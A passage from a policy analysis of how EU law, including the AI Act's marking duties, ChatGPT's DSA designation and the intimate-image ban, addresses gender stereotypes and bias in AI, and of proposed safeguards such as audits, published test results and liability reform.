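Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that they are artificial. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council delayed the marking duty by four months, to 2 December. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of existing people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

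The school story would therefore carry a mark that software can detect, but the pupils might never see a label, because drawings of invented engineers are not deepfakes and the story isn't meant to inform the public. Even from a visible label, the pupils would learn only that AI had made the pictures, not that real engineering firms employ women.

Henkemeier and Goodger criticise the second draft of a separate code on labelling for not mentioning gender. More attention to gender might help with sexual deepfakes, but it could do little about stereotypes as long as the code only covers how to show that content is artificial.

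The marks could still reduce stereotypes indirectly. Developers who collect web pages to train a new model could use the marks to filter out AI-generated text. If the marks survive when people copy and edit the text, this would weaken the feedback loop in which one model's biased output becomes training data for the next.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The DSA imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with this status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT was far above the threshold, with 159 million monthly users (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

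The European Commission has given OpenAI four months to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service and algorithms, according to *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Systemic risk here doesn't have to come from advanced capabilities, as it does in the AI Act. The assessment must cover fundamental rights, effects on minors, and users' physical and mental wellbeing, according to CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*. The Commission supervises OpenAI together with Ireland's media regulator and can investigate its systems directly.

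The DSA lists non-discrimination and gender-based violence among the subjects of these assessments. In November 2025, a European board of national regulators identified both as recurring concerns in its first annual report on systemic risks, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

A single sexist story is not a systemic risk, but if ChatGPT usually leaves women out of stories about engineering, OpenAI may have to consider the combined effect on everyone who reads them. OpenAI could argue that a stereotyped story doesn't affect the right to non-discrimination because it doesn't deny anyone anything. It could also argue that writing stories is unrelated to searching the web, although the Commission's decision names ChatGPT and not just its search function. OpenAI's first assessment isn't due until January, so it is too early to know how the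 Commission will treat these arguments.

An analysis cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology gives some reason for doubt. It found that in the first round of assessments, other companies' platforms focused on risks from what users post and neglected risks from the design of their own services. This approach would work badly for a chatbot, because its own model produces the stories.

The DSA also covers AI built into platforms and search engines that the Commission has already designated, such as the chatbot Grok on X. The July 2026 amendment made the DSA assessment the starting point for checking such systems under the AI Act. But the provider of an image generator with 10 million users in the EU does not have to carry out this assessment, however stereotyped the pictures are. If the teacher used a small company's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, this part of the DSA would not apply.

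### The ban on intimate images without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The best-known targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude one. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

The European Parliament and Council set different limits for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such images. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making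 such images.

| Situation | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for making nude pictures of people without their consent | Yes |
| A general image generator readily makes such pictures and has no adequate safeguards | Yes |
| A general image generator has safeguards that reliably prevent them | No |
| A business uses a lawful generator to make a realistic nude picture of a real woman without her consent | Yes, to the business |
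| An artist's AI tool makes an obviously cartoonish nude | No |
| An online shop shows a customer in new clothes without exposing intimate parts | No |
| A program only brightens an existing intimate picture | No |

Private users are not deployers, so a man who uses an app to make a nude picture of his former girlfriend would probably not break the ban, although the app's provider might. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women can fill part of this gap, since it requires countries to make it a crime to publish such images if this is likely to cause the victim serious harm.

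Lawmakers chose a ban because they regarded these images as a form of sexual violence, mainly against women, that can cause lasting psychological harm and that AI makes possible on a large scale. The images can also affect politics. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes sexualised attacks on female politicians and journalists that aim to discredit them and deter them from public life. Labelling the images wouldn't prevent these harms, because a fake nude can humiliate a woman even if everyone knows it is fake.

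The lawmakers accepted that the ban restricts freedom of expression. They considered it proportionate because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, exempts images made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers of general systems.

These limits don't work for ordinary stereotypes. The engineers in the school story are invented, so there is nobody to give or refuse consent. A single picture of a male engineer is also harmless, and the problem arises only if nearly all pictures of engineers show men. A ban on systems that produce stereotyped pictures would cover practically every image generator, including Nova Canvas, which produced the least stereotyped pictures in Contreras's test.

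### Should the law leave lawful stories and pictures alone?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, so an author may publish a children's book in which every engineer is a man. It would be odd to forbid the same story because AI helped to write it. An authority enforcing such a ban would also have to decide which stories are stereotyped, and an author could have good reason to include few female engineers in a story set in a shipyard in 1950.

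Legal pressure could even make the output worse. Companies that fear a fine may set their models to avoid gender wherever possible, and such caution may be why women and girls almost disappeared from the AI-written animal stories. There is also little evidence on how stereotyped AI stories affect readers, so the benefit of restricting such stories is uncertain.

If a teacher requests a story about engineers without specifying their gender and the system makes them men, the stereotype isn't her opinion. The provider already shapes such defaults during post-training. It could make the engineers more varied by default and still let users request a story about men.

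An AI system makes the same kind of choice for a huge number of users, so many small harms can add up to a wider pattern of discrimination. Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, argues that risk-based rules tend to focus on separate, measurable harms and can miss such patterns.

This could happen with Contreras's figures for male-dominated jobs, in which men make up 93 percent of the people in the images and 81.1 percent of the workforce. Suppose a child sees ten pictures in a year, each showing one person in such a job. If the pictures are independent, the chance that all ten show men is 0.93¹⁰, or 48 percent. If they matched the workforce, it would be 0.811¹⁰, or 12 percent. About four times as many children would see no women in these jobs, although no single picture is inaccurate.

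Freedom of expression is a good reason not to let an authority decide what a story may contain. It is a much weaker reason not to make providers count how often women appear in their systems' output and publish the results, because users could still write and read whatever they liked. OpenAI may have to do something similar for ChatGPT under the DSA, but most providers of chatbots and image generators have no such duty.

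## What further safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

Most of the proposals would make companies test more or let more people see the results. The evidence is strongest for publishing results and weaker for impact assessments and more diverse development teams. Extending EU equality law to media and schools, perhaps the most ambitious idea, would need the consent of every EU government.

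### What the Commission has promised

The European Commission's *Gender Equality Strategy 2026-2030* (2026), adopted on 5 March, contains few new measures on AI. It warns of gender bias in recruitment, staff evaluation and algorithmic management (software that assigns tasks, sets shifts or rates employees). The rest of that passage mostly describes duties already in the AI Act.

| Subject | What the Commission plans | Is it new? |
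|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI at work | Apply the AI Act, including its fundamental rights impact assessments | No |
| Algorithmic management | Consider rules in a planned Quality Jobs Act | Yes, but only a possibility |
| Technical standards | Encourage standards bodies to take account of women, and promote equal representation in their governance | Partly, and voluntary |
| Goods and services | Report in 2029 on why Directive 2004/113 is "under-used" | Yes |
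| Equality data | Recommend breaking data down by sex and other grounds | Yes, but not binding |
| Online violence against women | Enforce the DSA and, if necessary, issue guidelines for very large platforms | Partly |

In *Gender Equality Strategy 2026*, its analysis of the Commission's plans, the European Women's Lobby welcomed the references to AI at work. But the umbrella group had wanted the Commission to lead, instead of relying on individual deployers to apply the Act well. It also complained that the strategy proposes no legally binding measures.

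EIGE's *Union of Equality*, the agency's advice to the Commission before the strategy came out, called for a mandatory gender impact assessment as part of the fundamental rights assessment, third-party audits, and penalties instead of self-regulation. The Commission adopted none of these.

Henkemeier and Goodger criticise the Commission for still treating AI mainly as a tool for making harmful content rather than as something that can reproduce inequality by design. The criticism is slightly unfair, since the Commission's strategy does mention biased recruitment, but its most concrete enforcement plans concern deepfakes and online abuse.

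### Independent audits before sale

A firm that sells a CV-ranking tool will do its own assessment of the tool. EIGE wants outside auditors to look for bias in tools used for hiring, retention and promotion. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act through a Gender Lens*, a study for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Karagianni (2025) also calls for mandatory audits and for independent bodies that can hold developers to account.

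The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks support the idea of outside audits, because models that passed a simple test showed bias in a realistic one. An auditor would have less reason than the firm being audited to stop after the simple test, but would be less independent if that firm chose and paid them.

New York City's audit law shows how a duty to audit hiring software can fail. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports on the websites of only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to need an audit. An EU rule that placed the duty on the software's seller would avoid that problem.

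As long as a firm chooses the fairness metric and the tolerance for its hiring tool, an auditor can only confirm that the tool meets the firm's own target. Audits would work much better if the standard on bias required the same measurements for every hiring tool.

The direct cost of verifying compliance seems modest. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated it at €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000. A shortage of qualified auditors could be a bigger obstacle.

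*Multi-stakeholder guidelines on how to address gender bias in AI systems* (Munarini, 2025), another study for the foundation, suggests a cheaper check for small firms: public red-teaming, in which campaigners, researchers and ordinary users try to make a system fail. Outsiders can discover a lot this way. Munarini describes a test by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in which Facebook showed an ad for a truck-driving job in Germany to 4,864 men and 386 women. But outsiders can't test a CV tool unless its owner gives them access.

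### Publishing the results

Applicants have no right to see how a tool performed for women and men. Henkemeier and Goodger want enough transparency for users and regulators to challenge discriminatory decisions before those decisions do harm, and Munarini wants providers to open their datasets to outside comment.

The best evidence that publicity works comes from tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs and published the results, naming the companies. The programs made almost no mistakes with light-skinned men but many with dark-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

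| Company | Errors for dark-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The second test also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named. Their error rates for dark-skinned women were 31.4 and 22.5 percent. Those two companies might have had higher error rates anyway, so the comparison makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that publicity caused the improvement.

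Publishing the test results would cost little where the Act already requires the tests. The main risk is that companies would improve their published scores without otherwise reducing stereotypes in their systems. An authority could reduce this risk by changing the test cases each year.

### Testing combinations of characteristics

*Gender Shades* also shows why testers should look at sex and ethnicity together, since an average for all women would have hidden much of the problem. The European Women's Lobby objects that the strategy contains no legal definition of intersectionality, and Karagianni wants a clear definition of intersectional discrimination. A definition would help most in court, where the *Parris* ruling still hinders claims based on a combination of grounds.

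For testers, the difficulty is small numbers. If a tool selects a share *p* of a group of *n* people, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool selects 20 percent. For 500 women, the margin of error on the selection rate is 3.5 percentage points. If the tester divides the applicants by sex, six ethnic groups and three age bands, there are 36 groups of about 28 people, and the margin rises to 15 points, so a real gap of 10 points would be hard to tell from chance.

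Records of real applicants can cover only a few combinations of characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity, unless the firm pools data from many employers. A tester can avoid this limit by making up as many CVs as necessary for each group. New York's rules already require auditors to report selection rates for combinations of sex and ethnicity, so reporting results this way is feasible.

### Testing models in every EU language

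The main argument for testing in every language is that fixes made in English carry over unevenly, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found.

Producing the test material is cheap. If a provider generated 1,000 stories about people at work in each of the EU's 24 official languages, at 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per story, the total would be 9.6 million tokens. At an assumed price of €10 per million tokens, that would cost about €100. Native speakers would still have to check a sample, which would take 120 hours if they spent three minutes on each of 100 stories per language.

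OpenAI and Google could easily afford this, and most smaller developers could afford it too. But counting women and men in stories would not show how a model ranks CVs, so firms that build hiring tools on the model would still need their own tests.

### Impact assessments by more employers

Most private employers don't have to do the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, and the assessment doesn't specifically mention women or men. EIGE and Karagianni propose adding a gender impact assessment. In Karagianni's version, the deployer would collect data broken down by gender and examine how the system affects people of each gender, whether it reinforces existing inequalities, and how gender interacts with characteristics such as disability or age.

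The Quality Jobs Act could extend safeguards to private employers. On 30 November 2026, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reported that Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks to equality before introducing an algorithmic management system and for as long as they use it. In a recent EU survey, 42 percent of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies used AI or algorithmic management.

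Aloisi and De Stefano also point out that some management software falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI. A fixed rule that a manager writes for assigning shifts can disadvantage carers just as much as one learned from data, but the Act may not apply to it.

There is little evidence that gender impact assessments change decisions. EU governments have long committed to considering gender in their policies, yet EIGE scores them at only 34 percent on average for using the tools designed for this. Karagianni herself warns that merging the gender assessment with the Act's other procedures could lead to ineffective duplication.

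A short assessment might avoid the worst of this. The haulage company that rejected Anna could ask the tool's provider for separate results for women and men, then consider whether its own applicants differ from the people in those results, for example because many have taken career breaks. That would take hours rather than weeks, but only works if the provider has the results and shares them.

### More women in teams and committees

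Munarini wants providers to set targets for diversity in AI teams and leadership, and to measure diversity among the people actively involved in design, not just among everyone they hire. Munarini also wants employers who buy a system to get demographic information about the people who built it.

The programming experiment by Cowgill and colleagues gives only limited support for a law requiring mixed teams, because women's programs were no less biased than men's. Such a law might help women's careers without making the software fairer. Employers also learn more about a tool from its test results than from its developers' gender, and telling customers the makeup of a team of five could expose individuals' ethnicity or disability.

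The case for including the people affected is stronger for standards committees, because they decide which differences between women and men a provider must measure. That decision is partly political, and people who bear the consequences have a good claim to take part in it. Karagianni warns of tokenism, in which a committee invites women or minority groups but changes nothing. The Commission plans only to promote equal representation in the standards bodies' governance, which does little to prevent this.

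### Equality law for media and schools

In *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2021), a report for the European Commission, Gerards and Xenidis identified Directive 2004/113's exclusion of media, advertising and education as a gap. The Commission wants evidence for future action on gaps in the law's scope, so its 2029 report could lead to a proposal to close this one.

The arguments for media and for schools are quite different. The EU already bans racial discrimination in education. Extending that ban to sex would place little burden on schools, because they have no good reason to mark girls down.

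Media content requires much more judgement. Britain's advertising regulator has banned harmful gender stereotypes since 2019, and one of its first rulings concerned a cream cheese advertisement in which two distracted fathers left their babies on a conveyor belt. The regulator thought the advertisement suggested that men can't look after children, while the company said it showed fathers taking responsibility for childcare. Officials would face such disputes far more often if the rule covered every AI-generated story and picture.

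### Easier compensation

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it said would help in cases such as discrimination in recruitment. If a claim was plausible, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If Anna had proved, for instance, that the software firm neglected its duties on data, the court could also have presumed that this neglect caused the tool's output. She would still have had to base her claim on national law and prove that she lost the job opportunity because of the output.

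The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does not fill the gap. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. But it compensates only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Its preamble specifies that discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

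A woman could therefore claim under the directive if defective diagnostic software missed her heart attack, but not if a defective CV tool rejected her job application. In the second case, she can still sue the employer under sex discrimination law, but she may struggle to get the evidence.

A narrower reform would address that problem. The Pay Transparency Directive already requires countries to let courts order employers to disclose relevant evidence in equal pay cases. Lawmakers could extend this rule to recruitment cases and to the software firm. Firms would face some legal costs and would want protection for trade secrets, but they would owe compensation only if a court found discrimination.

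### The feminist critique

Karagianni's more basic objection, beyond missing audits, is that the Act reflects a narrow understanding of gender and puts product safety ahead of fundamental rights. The words "gender equality" appear only in two recitals of the preamble, which create no duties of their own, and in the article on voluntary codes. She describes diverse design teams as mandatory under the Act, but they are only an optional part of those voluntary codes.

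The argument is strongest when it concerns what a system treats as normal. Karagianni describes an Italian court case about an algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. The algorithm downgraded riders who missed a shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead, whatever their reason. The court ruled against Deliveroo because the algorithm treated people who were ill or on strike as unreliable. Karagianni adds that a rider with severe menstrual pain often can't give a day's notice either.

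Correcting the statistics, for example by making sure that equally "reliable" women and men get equally good shifts, doesn't remove the bias if "reliable" means never ill, pregnant or needed at home. The system still measures everyone against a worker with few such interruptions, and more men than women fit that description. A company wouldn't find this problem by comparing error rates, because the mistake is in the definition of "reliable". This is why Munarini wants organisations to ask first whether they should use AI for a task at all.

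Karagianni also objects that the Act mentions women but not transgender, non-binary or intersex people. *How Computers See Gender* (2019) shows that this omission can matter. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial programs that label faces by gender. The programs were right for about 98 percent of women and men who were not transgender, but for only about 70 percent of transgender men. They were wrong about every non-binary person, because their only labels were "male" and "female". A provider could equalise its results for women and men without noticing these errors.

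EU equality law has a similar limit. The Court of Justice treats discrimination because of gender reassignment as sex discrimination, but Karagianni notes that the court has not extended this protection to non-binary or intersex people. She wants the law to cover gender identity explicitly.

Better wording alone would not reveal this bias, because there may be too few non-binary applicants to measure it reliably. If ten of 1,000 applicants are non-binary and the tool selects 20 percent of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 25 percentage points. Testers could instead submit pairs of CVs that differ only in title or pronouns, such as "Ms" and the gender-neutral "Mx". This test is cheap, and a provider could run it now without waiting for lawmakers to agree on a definition of gender.

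### The case against more rules

Every new duty costs money, and the burden is heaviest for small firms. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for the average high-risk system. With verification, the total comes to 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that a firm without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which is 10 to 17 percent of annual sales for a firm with a turnover of €2 million. Large competitors can spread the expense over many products, so rules meant to control powerful companies could strengthen their position.

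This is a serious objection to long procedures, but less so to short tests. The Act also lets small firms have simpler quality management systems than large ones. But a firm with few employees can't make a bias test much smaller, because the sample size needed to detect a gap doesn't depend on the size of the firm.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, told the Commission in 2020 that AI can help correct human bias, and recommended investment in debiasing research and easier access to diverse data. If a manager discriminates and a well-designed tool doesn't, rules that keep the tool off the market hurt women. But only a comparison can show whether a particular tool is fairer than the managers it would replace, so this argument is a reason to pay for testing as well as to keep the rest of the paperwork short.

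Another fear is that officials would impose a contested view of gender. Zamfir points out in *EU action against harmful gender stereotypes* that EU action must respect pluralism and freedom of thought and religion. People are free to believe that women and men have different roles, but the law can restrict how they act on that belief if doing so risks discrimination or violence. Surveys from 2024 found that most EU citizens reject harmful stereotypes, but in some countries many still think that women should be the main carers in a family.

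The objection is strong against a rule on what a story may contain or a single official definition of gender, but it has little force against a hiring test. People who disagree about gender roles can still agree that an employer should not reject Anna and accept an identical application from Andreas.

Some critics say that existing equality law would be enough if authorities enforced it. The Deliveroo and Facebook cases support this view, since neither depended on the AI Act. The Commission has also described Directive 2004/113 as under-used, which suggests that new law may not be the first priority. But applicants can't enforce a right if they don't know that a tool treated them differently, and Meta faced no immediate penalty when it rejected the French finding against it. Better-funded equality bodies would help applicants find out about such treatment only if those bodies could also get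 test results.

### How could the law change?

The Commission can make some changes through delegated acts, which are rules that fill in or amend details of a law. They take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Other changes need a new law. The table is based on the 2024 version of the AI Act and the EU treaties.

| Change | Legal route | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of hiring tools | Delegated act | Commission, if Parliament and Council don't object |
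| New high-risk uses in areas already listed, such as education | Delegated act | The same |
| More documentation from providers of general-purpose models | Delegated act | The same |
| Impact assessments by private employers | Amendment of Article 27, or a Quality Jobs Act | Parliament and a qualified majority of governments |
| A ban on intersectional discrimination at work | Amendment of Directive 2006/54 | The same |
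| Equality rules for media and schools | Amendment of Directive 2004/113 | All governments, with Parliament's consent |

The power to add high-risk uses covers only those that pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed, which would be hard to show for stories written for a class. Media is not a listed area, so adding it would take a new law.

Unanimity is hard to reach on this subject. In 2020 Poland rejected joint EU conclusions on AI and fundamental rights because of the term "gender equality", and Karagianni largely blames Polish opposition for the term's absence from early drafts of the Act. In 2025 governments had still not agreed on a separate directive on discrimination outside work, which the Commission proposed in 2008.

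The AI Act also requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list, and by August 2029 it must evaluate the entire Act. The rules for hiring tools start in December 2027, so the Commission will have at most eight months of experience with them when it writes the 2028 report.

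The "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together, could also lead to changes. The Commission opened it in November 2025. Women's organisations could use it to argue for closing gaps between the AI Act, the DSA and equality law. But the Commission started it as part of an effort to reduce burdens on business, so it could just as easily lead to fewer duties.
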